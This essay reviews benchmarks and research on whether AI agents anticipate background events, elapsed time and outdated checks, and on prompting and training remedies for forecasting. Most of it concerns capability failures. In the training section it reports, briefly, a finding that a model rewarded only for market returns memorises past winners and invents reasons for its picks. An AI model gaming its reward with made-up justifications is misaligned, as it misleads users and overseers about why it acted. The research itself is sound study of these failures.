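*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent operates a simulated phone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar, shopping and taxis. The clock keeps running while the model thinks. Events happen at set times or set intervals after other events, so a friend's email might arrive while the agent is still deciding what to do.

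The agent learns about events through notifications, which have three settings. The lowest reports only the user's messages. The default adds incoming emails and texts, and changes to orders, taxi rides and the calendar. The highest reports everything, including new products in the shop. The agent can also open an app to check for changes. If the phone had a hotel app, a stranger's booking would probably trigger a notification only at the highest setting.

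A program scores each run by comparing every action that changes something against a list of required actions written by people. Reading doesn't affect the score, but the agent fails the scenario if it misses a required change or makes an extra one. When the timing of an action matters, the agent must act no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

GPT-5, set to reason at length, had the best overall score in September 2025, at 42.1%. It was still first on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* as of June 2026, but only because the leaderboard had no entries newer than September 2025. *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for later models. The table shows the percentage of scenarios completed in the five main categories.

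| Category | Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) | GPT-5, high reasoning (2025) | GLM-5.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 57.9 | 69.2 | 71.2 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| Search | 59.8 | 79.6 | 83.8 | 92.8 | 96.2 |
| Ambiguity | 24.2 | 51.9 | 39.4 | 40.6 | 46.9 |
| Adaptability | 38.1 | 40.4 | 56.9 | 45.9 | 55.0 |
| Time | 8.1 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Average of the five | 37.6 | 48.2 | 50.5 | 52.0 | 56.4 |

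GPT-5's 42.1% also includes two harder categories, which add random disruptions or make the agent work through other agents. On the same five categories, GPT-5 scores 48.2% and GPT-5.5 scores 56.4%.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher Time scores on a smaller version of the test with 32 scenarios per category. Simple agents built on DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored between 21.9% and 28.1%. A system whose sub-agents could ask a coordinator for new instructions during a task reached 37.5% with Gemini 3 Flash. These results are not comparable with GPT-5.5's 4.4%, because the scenarios differ and a Time score depends heavily on how fast a model runs and how the test counts its thinking time. None of these comparisons includes the GPT-6 models or the latest Claude models.

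### When the instructions announce the change

The Adaptability scenarios are a weaker test of neglect than they may seem, because the user's instructions usually mention the change in advance. In one, the agent has to arrange to view a property with a friend, and the user tells it to change the booking if the friend suggests another property or time. The friend's reply then triggers a notification.

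The equivalent instruction for the hotel would be "ask for the room, and if the hotel writes back that it has gone, take the cheaper one". This warns the agent that the room might go, and the hotel's reply would be hard to miss, so an agent that gets the task wrong either failed to revise its plan or made an ordinary mistake elsewhere in the task. The events in this category are also always responses to something the agent did, such as sending a message, so they don't test whether the agent thinks of events that would have happened anyway.

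### Missing a deadline by thinking

In one Time scenario, the agent asks the user's colleagues who is ordering a taxi, and must order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The order counts if it comes between 2:55 and 3:25. Suppose the agent checks for replies at 3:00, finds none, and thinks for 40 seconds before ordering. It expected that nobody might reply, noticed that nobody had, and chose the right action, but its order comes 15 seconds too late to count.

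Froger and colleagues repeated the Time scenarios without counting the time the models spent generating text. GPT-5's score rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 8.1% to 26.7%. When that time was counted, GPT-5 did worse the more it reasoned, scoring 5.2% with minimal reasoning, 2.3% with low and 0.0% with high. GPT-5 therefore scored 0.0% largely because it was slow. Slowness may also largely explain GPT-5.5's 4.4%, but only a run that doesn't count generation time could confirm this.

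GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the scenarios when the delay was removed. Some of these require several actions within a few seconds, which is difficult for an agent that can make only one tool call at a time. Others may involve the same kinds of mistake as in the rest of the benchmark.

A slow agent could also be neglecting its own thinking time. The phone has a tool that gives the current time, so an agent could learn that each step takes it 40 seconds. It could then check for replies at 2:30 and place the order at 3:10. Planning this way does not help when the user wants shoes bought as soon as they are in stock, because the agent cannot start early. Time includes both kinds of scenario, and scoring them separately would show whether slow models fail even when they could have allowed for the delay.

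Negotiations provide more direct evidence that models lose track of time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of language models had four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer, with elapsed time calculated at 150 words per minute. Some pairs knew only the total time, while others were also told the time remaining at each turn. These updates often led to substantially more agreements. When the limit was a number of turns instead, the models almost always reached a deal, so they could negotiate within a limit when they could count towards it.

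### Failures with and without an error message

Comparing announced and unannounced versions of a similar problem can show how much noticing matters. ToolMaze, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues also used, does this with faulty tools, which return either an error message or a wrong result that looks normal. Either fault can be temporary, so that trying again works, or permanent, so that the agent needs another way to do the task.

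| Tasks completed | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 70.0% | 71.3% | 75.8% |
| Temporary fault, error message | 67.3% | 59.8% | 60.0% |
| Temporary fault, no message | 16.8% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| Permanent fault, error message | 26.8% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Permanent fault, no message | 14.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% |

With an error message, GPT-5.5 recovered from nearly all temporary faults. Without one, it completed only about a sixth of the tasks, probably failing most of the others because it didn't notice the fault. The agents struggled with permanent faults even with an error message. They knew something was wrong but couldn't find another way to do the task, which suggests that they had trouble revising their plans or lacked the necessary skill.

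These scores don't show that the agents neglected background events. Agents have little reason to expect a wrong answer from a tool that has always worked, and an agent that doubted every result would never finish. The hotel agent is in a different position because it knows other people book rooms.

Yang and colleagues use almost the same hotel example in their method, which adds unexpected events to existing tasks to produce training material. After the agent confirms that a room is available, a simulated guest reserves it. The agent may receive a full notification, a partial one, or none. Comparing full notification with none on the same tasks would be a cleaner test of whether agents notice changes than ToolMaze is, because the change itself would be identical.

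### Reports that arrive during the work

Many agents now delegate parts of a task to sub-agents and continue working while they wait. An agent planning a trip might send one sub-agent to find a hotel and another to compare flights. In *Async-RBench*, Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents handle the sub-agents' reports. They gave nine agents 200 tasks and ran each task three times in two ways, with reports arriving either one by one during the work or together after every sub-agent had finished.

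All nine agents did worse when reports arrived during the work, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points. Their average success rate was 26.0%, compared with 29.7% when all the reports arrived at once. The sub-agents ran separately for each version, so their reports could differ, but it would be surprising if all nine agents did worse by chance. Agents that received everything at once still failed about 70% of the tasks, so the timing of the reports cannot explain most failures.

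How an agent handled a particular report is hard to judge from its success on the whole task, so Zeng and colleagues also scored the response to one important report in each task. Half of the score was for the result and half was for the process, which included making necessary changes, keeping work that was still valid and repeating checks where needed. The agents' average scores ranged from 19.2 to 45.1 out of 100.

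In a control experiment, researchers measured how three agents would score if they ignored the report completely. They had each agent continue without seeing the report, then scored the continuation as if the agent had seen it. The agents scored 3.7 to 16.1 this way, compared with 19.2 to 39.7 when they saw the report. A program written to respond correctly to each report scored at least 96.4. The agents therefore used the reports, but not well, and instructing them to replan after each one added only 2.6 to 3.5 points.

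The lowest average score, 8.6, was for duplicate reports. If a sub-agent sends the same booking confirmation twice, the main agent should not book a second room. An agent that assumed nothing had changed might do well here, so the static-world assumption does not explain the low score.

Some agents also finished before the important report arrived, and scored zero. In one scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a sub-agent still had plans that the task required. Ending the run cancelled the sub-agent, so the plans never arrived. This comes closer to neglect, because the main agent had itself delegated the work and had good reason to expect a report.

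### Acting on an outdated check

If an agent books a room based on a check it made ten minutes earlier, the room may no longer be free. Software engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) looks for it in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. It labels a task vulnerable if one step reads information that a later step needs to still be true. The label shows where an agent could go wrong but doesn't measure how often agents do.

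*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) traces the problem in web-browsing agents to the delay between seeing a page and acting on it. The page can change while the model is choosing an action, and the agent's click then lands on the new version. A browser can't check the page and click in a single step, so checking again just before clicking shortens the delay but does not eliminate it.

Not every change should stop the agent. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes that make an action wrong from harmless ones. Suppose the hotel adds a photo to the room's page. A safeguard that cancels the booking whenever the page changes would do so here for no reason. A better safeguard checks the relevant facts at the moment of booking, such as whether the room is still available at the same price. Agents can also be wrong about whether their own actions succeeded.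 If the hotel's reply gets lost after the booking has gone through, an agent that tries again may book a second room.

Such safeguards can hide neglect. If the hotel's system prevents double bookings, an agent that never thought about other guests will see an error message, choose another room and complete the task. Its forecast was as bad as that of an agent whose user arrives to find no room.

### Misjudging how much time has passed

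Whether a check is out of date depends on how long ago it was made and how quickly the facts change. A hotel room that was free a minute ago is probably still free, but after a week the agent should look again. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make this distinction. They wrote conversations in which a user asks about something the agent has already looked up, and varied the time before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should check again or answer from the information it already had. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which these people showed a clear preference.

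Each model's score is the average of how often it checked when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they didn't. A model that always checks gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. This result reflects ignorance rather than neglect, because the models could not tell how much time had passed.

When every message had a timestamp, no model scored above 65%. Most models checked more often, but they did so whether or not people wanted a new check. Models also checked more in longer conversations, perhaps using the number of messages as a substitute for elapsed time. The Qwen3 models often seem not to have considered time at all, since fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts quoted a timestamp.

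This experiment comes closest to testing whether agents expect change. Nothing in the conversation reveals a change, so the agent has to judge how likely one is. The timestamps were in the prompt, and the models seem to have made little use of them, which meets the first two conditions for neglect. The evidence on the third is weaker because a short reminder that the environment may change and that time has passed had little effect, so some models may not have known how quickly such facts go out of date. The models were also judged against people's preferences rather than whether anything had really changed, and they are now more than a year old.

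### Knowing the date and ignoring it

An agent can work out that time has passed and still give advice as if it hadn't. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models notes about an appointment, such as a medical check-up on May 6, and how to prepare for it. The user returned one or four months after the appointment and asked how to plan the evening. A sensible answer would not tell the user to fast for a check-up whose date had passed.

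Four of the models showed their reasoning. When the question didn't include the date, they looked it up in 105 of 112 replies written after the appointment. In 342 of 346 cases across three versions of the test in which they had the date, their reasoning stated that the appointment had passed. In 116 of those cases, they still told the user to prepare for it.

Nearly all of these contradictions came from two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (58 of 87 cases) and Qwen3.5-397B (53 of 88). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced none in 84 cases. The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, never looked up the date after the appointment had passed, and 25 of its 26 scorable replies treated the appointment as still to come. It gave the same wrong advice as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, but for a different reason: it failed to notice the change, while they failed to revise their advice.

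When the prompt stated that the date had passed, the error fell from 73 of 123 replies to none. Most of the models had already concluded this in their reasoning, so the statement mainly made it more prominent. The error resembles neglect, but the models were overlooking something that had already happened, not failing to predict it. The notes also included an old plan to rest "tonight" and continue preparing the next day, which the models could easily copy into an answer about this evening.

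### From a low score to a forecasting error

The tests differ in what they tell the agent, and this determines which failure a low score can reveal.

| Test | Does the agent know that a change may come? | How can it learn that the change has happened? | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2, Adaptability | Yes, from the instructions | A notification | Not revising |
| Gaia2, Time | Usually, from the instructions | A notification or the clock | Acting too late |
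| ToolMaze, no error message | No | By doubting a normal-looking result | Not noticing |
| Async-RBench | Yes, it is waiting for reports | The report itself | Not revising, or finishing too early |
| Repeated questions with timestamps | Only by judging the elapsed time | By checking again | Not expecting |
| Appointments that have passed | Yes, the notes give the date | The clock | Not noticing or not revising, depending on the model |

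The agent does not have to state a forecast in any of these tests. An agent can expect another guest to book the room and still fail because it thinks too slowly, books the wrong replacement or sends an unnecessary message. It can also succeed without considering other guests if a notification arrives in time. Even the repeated questions measure only whether the agent checks again, which depends both on how likely it thinks a change is and on how much effort it thinks a check is worth.

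Researchers could separate the three failures by pausing a single task at different points. The agent would have records of how quickly similar rooms had sold, so researchers could compare its answer with a correct probability. Just before it books, they would copy the session and ask the copy how likely the room is to be free. They would then have a simulated guest take the room, with a notification in half of the runs, and ask another copy whether the room is still free. The original agent would continue without seeing either question, so neither could remind it of the other guests. Some runs should have a fully booked hotel where cancellations are common, so that an agent that always expects the worst does not look like a good forecaster.

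## Prompts and simulators as remedies

Developers can try to improve an agent's forecasts without retraining its model by changing the prompt or by giving the agent a simulator in which to try out actions. These remedies target different parts of the formula in the first section. Asking the agent about other actors targets P(b | H, a), the chance of each background event. A simulator targets P(O | H, a, b), what would follow from the action and the event together. Telling the agent to replan makes it start again from an updated history, H. Asking it about base rates bypasses the sum, as the outside view does.

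### Asking for the base rate first

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B). The models answered 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024. The control prompt asked only for a probability. Another prompt told the model to estimate how often similar events had happened, then adjust that figure to the case. A third asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur.

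The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, 2026). The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, only slightly better than always answering 50%.

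| Prompt | Change in Brier score from the control | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 13.4 points |
| How many of 100 similar cases? | −0.014 | 15.2 points |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 points |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 | 13.9 points |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 points |

If an event's true probability is q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². A forecaster who is always 12 percentage points off therefore scores 0.12², or about 0.014, worse than one who forecasts the true probability. The best prompt improved the score by about that much.

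None of the improvements was statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts. A simpler analysis found significant gains for both base-rate prompts, but it did not account for the same models answering the same questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also helped as much as asking for the base rate, so the models may have benefited from the chance to reason rather than from thinking about past cases. The prompt for Bayesian reasoning, however, made forecasts significantly worse. It moved them furthest from 50% without making them more accurate, and the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

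In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts, added prompts from other sources, and included the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Again, no prompt significantly improved accuracy. Asking for both the base rate and step-by-step reasoning made no difference.

One prompt, written by superforecasters, worsened the score by 0.023. It instructed the model to come up with two or three statements that would make the event more or less likely if they were true, and to give the odds of the event in each case. This resembles the sum in the formula, but the prompt had no step for estimating how likely the statements were. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of bankruptcy if its main lender withdraws and an 8% chance otherwise, and the lender has a 5% chance of withdrawing. The correct forecast is 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 8, or about 11%. Averaging the two cases gives 34%.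 Forecasts made with this prompt averaged 50%, while each model's average across all prompts was between 41% and 45%, so the models may have made this kind of mistake.

Later evidence doesn't show a clear benefit from base-rate prompts either. Vivalt's reference-class prompt did not consistently help newer models forecast experiments, and the Metaculus bots that explicitly estimated base rates did no better than the others.

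### Asking what happens if everyone does the same

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested a prompt about other actors in a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, and then they can talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses. Two other versions replace the lake with a pasture or a river but use the same arithmetic.

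A lake holds 100 tons of fish. If five agents catch 10 tons each in a month, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. An agent that ignores the others might think it alone can take 50 tons every month. If two agents do this, they empty the lake in the first month.

Most of the 2024 models exhausted the resource within a month or two. GPT-4o did best, but its agents lasted all 12 months in only 53% of runs. The researchers then tried "universalization", the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a line to each agent's memory stating that "if everyone takes more than" the sustainable amount, given as a number, the resource will shrink next month. Excluding two cases that already had the maximum survival time, the added line extended survival by an average of 4 months and raised each agent's total catch by 29 units.

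In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing experiment with three runs per model. An agent can sustainably catch at most 120 tons in 12 months.

| Model | Months survived without the line | Months survived with it | Tons per agent without the line | Tons per agent with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
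| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 | 27.3 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 120.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 71.3 | 115.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 119.4 | 120.0 |

The line in the prompt made agents cautious, but it also helped GPT-4o's agents, which had been catching too little, to catch 63% more without exhausting the lake.

However, the line may have helped mainly by giving the agents the answer. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio, Chezan and colleagues, 2026) tested recent small models and concluded that most of the improvement came from the number it contained rather than from the principle of universalization. Prompts that included numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) found that older models benefited significantly from explicit limits,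 while newer ones coped better when limits were only implied. *Theory of Scene* (2026) treats the line as a hint and removes it from its version of the simulation.

The failures without the line may not have come from neglecting the other agents, either. Each GPT-4o-mini agent ended up with exactly 20 tons, a fifth of the lake. If each one also asked for that much, the agents had allowed for the other four but left no fish to breed. Piatti and colleagues also compared survival times with the models' results on separate reasoning tests. Survival was most closely related to a test of sustainable choices without any group interaction (R² = 0.92), and less closely to a test that required a belief about what the other agents would do (R² = 0.82).

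Asking what would happen if everyone did the same is also different from asking what the others *will* do. The answers are similar when all five agents use the same model, as in the original experiment. Suppose instead that three agents catch 10 tons each and two catch 20. They leave 30 tons, which grow to 60, so the sustainable catch next month is only 6 tons each. An agent that assumes everyone caught 10 tons will expect a full lake. In Curvo and colleagues' experiments with mixed groups, a group of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted all 12 months, but a group of two DeepSeek-V3 agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents lasted only one.

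Asking directly about the other actors avoids this problem. In Diplomacy, such a question raised GPT-6-Sol's accuracy without giving it a number or any other new fact about the game, so that result is better evidence of neglect than the GovSim results.

### Asking for a new plan after every result

Zeng and colleagues tested a remedy for agents that receive new information but do not revise their plans. Whenever a sub-agent's report arrived, the prompt told the main agent to rebuild the rest of its plan from the current state of the task while keeping completed work.

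| Agent | Response score without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.1 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.2 | 21.9 |

The scores are out of 100, and the gains came with 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls. Zeng and colleagues did not report whether the agents rebuilt their plans, so some may have ignored the instruction and others may have made new plans that were no better.

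Rebuilding the plan would not correct every kind of mistake. In a sample of 106 runs, the most common problem was unreliable checking, such as a test that printed a failure message but did not register as a failure. An agent that trusts such a test will base its new plan on false information about the task. The instruction also comes too late to improve the original forecast.

### Giving the agent a simulator

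An agent that cannot work out what an action will do may be able to try it in a simulator first. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models this option in four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, navigating a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban puzzles by pushing boxes onto targets. The simulator was an exact copy of the task's environment, so its predictions were always correct.

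| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

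Six of the nine models did worse with access to a simulator that gave perfect predictions. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task, and its performance dropped the most. Requiring the agents to simulate actions before taking them lowered average success in all four kinds of task. A prompt that encouraged simulation hardly changed how often GPT-4o and GPT-5 used the simulator in the robot-arm tasks.

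Some agents misread some of the predictions, while others looped or kept replanning without making progress. Agents also tended to test a single idea instead of comparing several. Tasks with more simulator calls failed more often, but this doesn't show that the calls caused the failures, since an agent stuck on a hard puzzle will probably make more calls.

The models also answered questions about photographs, and could use a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never used it, and access to it changed each model's average accuracy by at most one percentage point.

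GPT-5's results on the frozen lake were more encouraging. Its success rate rose from 77% without the simulator to 89% with it. When GPT-5 had no simulator but had to write down a prediction before each move, it succeeded 82% of the time. The prompt may therefore have led GPT-5 to use some knowledge it already had, while the simulator supplied knowledge it lacked. But the evidence is thin, because the reported usage rates are consistent with a test of 64 games, in which a five-point gain is only about three games.

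These tasks provide little evidence about background events, because almost nothing in them changes unless the agent acts. A simulator can also omit the same events that the agent does. Suppose the agent booking a hotel room tests its plan on a copy of the booking site. The copy includes the room but not the other guests looking at it, so the room will always be free when the agent returns. To correct the forecast, the simulator would have to include a realistic chance that another guest books first, and the agent would have to run it many times.

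### Separating unused knowledge from missing knowledge

A general question can make a model use what it already knows, but it adds no new information. This limits prompts as a remedy, but researchers can use them to diagnose neglect by asking for a forecast, asking again with a general question added, and then supplying the missing facts.

In the earlier example, the shop agent forecast sales of 115 units after a price cut, when the correct expectation was 89. Suppose its records show that sales fall by 20 units at the end of every season but contain nothing about the rival.

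| What the prompt adds | Best forecast the agent can make | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the agent neglects the background) | 115 | 26 |
| "What else will change next week?" | 95 | 6 |
| The rival's 60% chance of cutting its price, and the 10 units this would cost | 89 | 0 |

Of the 26-unit error, 20 units came from neglect and 6 from ignorance. If the agent could have found the rival's past prices with one quick search, the other 6 units would also count as neglect, and the remedy would be to have the agent run that search.

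In practice the division is less exact. The question may help only because it gives the model more room to reason, so the comparison still needs a placebo. A model may also identify the event when asked but fail to use it in its forecast, for example by replying "the season is ending" and then forecasting 115 again.

### A prompt that asks for the baseline first

The following prompt applies these points to the shop. It is an illustration, not a tested remedy.

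A prompt for an agent considering a price cut for next week can require three steps before the agent recommends anything. First, the agent uses records from similar weeks to forecast next week's sales if the price stays the same and competitors do nothing new. Second, it lists the other people and businesses that could affect next week's sales. For each, it estimates the chance that they will act if the price stays the same, the chance that they will act if the price is cut, and how many sales this would add or remove. It writes "unknown" where it has no evidence, and looks up the answer if it can. Third, it uses these estimates to forecast sales with the price cut and without it, then subtracts the second forecast from the first to get the effect of the cut.

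The first step keeps the agent from using this week's sales of 100 as the baseline for next week. Because the season is ending, the correct baseline is 80. In the second step, the agent gives probabilities, which the superforecasters' prompt did not call for. It gives them twice because a rival may respond to the cut.

Those two probabilities distinguish the two cases in the first section. If the rival's chance of cutting its price is 0 when the agent keeps its price and 0.6 when the agent cuts it, the third step gives an effect of 9 units. If the chance is 0.6 either way, the effect is 15 units.

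## Training as a cause and as a remedy

A prompt can only bring out what a model already knows. Training changes the model's knowledge and habits, so it could either cause neglect of background events or correct it. Training could cause neglect if the agent practices in an environment that never changes unless the agent acts, or if it learns from past successes that were partly due to luck.

### Practice in a static world

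Developers often train agents on tasks in simulated apps, websites and databases. Yang and colleagues point out that in most of these environments, little changes during a task except through the agent's own actions. They developed DynaWeave to add unexpected events to such tasks.

In the earlier hotel example, the room had an 18% chance of being gone by the time the agent tried to book it. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for checking the room again and 10 points for a failed booking. A second check then avoids an expected loss of 1.8 points, so it is worth making. In a simulator without other guests, the agent still loses 1 point for the check but never gains anything from it, so training there rewards the agent for skipping it.

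### Crediting an action with luck

Suppose an agent can gamble or choose a safe option. The gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and loses 5 otherwise, so its average return is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5. The safe option always pays 1. A typical log of 100 tries of each would look like this:

| Return | Gambles with this return | Safe choices with this return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
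| −5 | 90 | 0 |

A model trained on this log to predict which action preceded a given return will output "gamble" for a return of 10. That is correct for the log, but an agent that acts on that output will lose 3.5 points per try on average. A longer log would not help, because every return of 10 would still follow a gamble.

In the formula from the first section, the background event b is whether the bet wins. A forecaster should give a win a weight of 0.1, but the bet won in every record that ended with 10, so a model that uses only those records effectively gives a win a weight of 1. This replaces the whole sum with the case in which the bet wins, just as the static-world assumption replaces it with the case in which nothing else happens.

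The Decision Transformer, a method published in 2021, chooses actions in this way. It labels each step in a log with the total reward that the agent went on to collect, and learns to predict the action from the situation and the label. To use the model, someone enters a high return as the label. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it chooses action a in situation s, given a requested return R, is

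P(a | s, R) ∝ P(a | s) · P(R | s, a)

The first factor is how often the log contains that action in that situation, and the second is how often the action led to exactly R. The action's other possible results do not appear.

Asking for a lower return does not always help. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which a gamble with an average return of −2.5 sometimes pays 1, the same as the safe option. A model asked for a return of 1 gambles a third of the time, so it averages (2/3) × 1 − (1/3) × 2.5, or about −0.17.

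They also proved which targets such a model can reliably reach, assuming unlimited data. Knowing that a record met the target must tell us nothing about how the environment behaved beyond what the earlier situations and actions already reveal. "An action that returns −3.5 on average" meets this condition, but "a return of 10" does not, because it reveals that the bet won.

### Conditioning on averages

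Paster and colleagues used this result to design a replacement called ESPER, which works in three steps:

1. One neural network sorts the records into clusters, while another tries to predict the environment's next state with the help of the cluster labels. Training pushes the first network toward labels that do not help with this prediction but do help predict the agent's actions.
2. The method calculates the average return in each cluster.
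3. A model learns to predict actions from the situation and the cluster's average return, instead of the return in the individual record.

In the example, the gambles form a cluster with an average return of −3.5, and the safe choices form one with an average return of 1. No cluster averages 10, so the highest return anyone can sensibly request is 1, and requesting it leads to the safe option.

The table shows each method's best average result on three tasks, out of a maximum of 1. CQL is a conventional method that estimates the value of each action. In Connect Four, the background events are the moves of an opponent that plays partly at random.

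| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) states the general principle that an agent should choose the best of the things it controls and average over the things it does not. Its method also gives each record a learned label, but penalizes any information in the label about rewards or next states that the history and action do not already provide. To choose an action, the method generates many possible labels, estimates the average return for each, and uses the label with the highest estimate.

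They also identify two weaknesses in ESPER. It does not account for randomness in the rewards themselves, and it can merge very different behaviors that have the same average return. For example, if passing an obstacle on the left is as good as passing on the right, a model that learns one policy for both may not commit to either.

Another solution is to label each action with its "advantage", the difference between its expected return and the average expected return in that situation. *ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a model this way. If the log contains equal numbers of gambles and safe choices, the average is −1.25. Every gamble then gets an advantage of −2.25, whether it won or lost, and every safe choice gets +2.25.

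### Whether language-model agents have this problem

These experiments used models trained on games and simulated control tasks, so they do not show that language-model agents credit their own actions for lucky outcomes. But developers often train language models to imitate successful attempts, which could have the same effect. Suppose an agent tries to book a hotel room 100 times without rechecking that it is available, and the room is gone in 18 of those attempts. If the developer keeps only the 82 successful attempts, the training data contains no example of a room becoming unavailable.

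Reinforcement learning trains a model on the rewards its attempts receive, so it can also use the failures. With enough attempts, the gamble's poor average becomes clear, but with only a few, luck can still distort the result. *RELACE* (2026) describes a related difficulty in assigning credit to each step of a long task. Even when a method compares actions taken in similar situations, the credit an action gets depends partly on later actions and changes in the environment. RELACE adjusts this credit by comparing the probability the model gives the action before and after it is shown the outcome. Within successful attempts, however, RELACE drops any downward adjustment, so this correction would not apply to a bad step that happened to work out.

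The closest evidence from training a language model comes from stock picking. *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model rewarded only for market returns learns to memorize past winners and invent reasons for choosing them. As a remedy, it uses another language model to give a score s, from 0 to 1, for how well the evidence, reasoning and decision agree. The method then multiplies a gain by 0.5 + s and a loss by 2 − s. A gain of 10% therefore counts as 5% if the reasoning scores 0 and as 15% if it scores 1.

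Sun and colleagues report that this reduced the problem and that the trained model generalized better to US stocks, which were not in the training data. But a well-argued choice can also succeed by luck, and this method rewards such a choice even more. The design does remove one source of luck by defining the reward as the return above the market index, so a model gets no credit for a rise in the whole market.

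Luck can also affect an agent without training, through lessons the agent writes for itself. In Nakayashiki's experiment, however, the harm came from unlucky failures rather than lucky successes. Telling the writer of the lesson to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced choices of the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, and letting the writer conclude that nothing needed to change, reduced these choices to 3.1%.

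### Comparing actions under the same luck

Another way to separate an action's effect from luck is to ask what a different action would have achieved under the same circumstances. Suppose the rival shop would cut its price with probability 0.6 regardless of what the agent does. The possible sales are then:

| | Rival cuts its price | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cuts its price | 85 | 95 |
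| Agent keeps its price | 70 | 80 |

In either column, the agent's price cut adds 15 units. If a model simulates each action separately, the rival will behave differently in the two simulations 48% of the time, and the difference in sales will then be 5 or 25 units instead of 15.

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, trained models to take a record of what happened and predict how it would have changed under another action, with the same chance events. When the environment was harder to predict than the effects of the action, these models were easier to train than ordinary world models and led to better decisions. Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, used recorded background events to reconsider past decisions about airline bookings and the allocation of cloud computing capacity.

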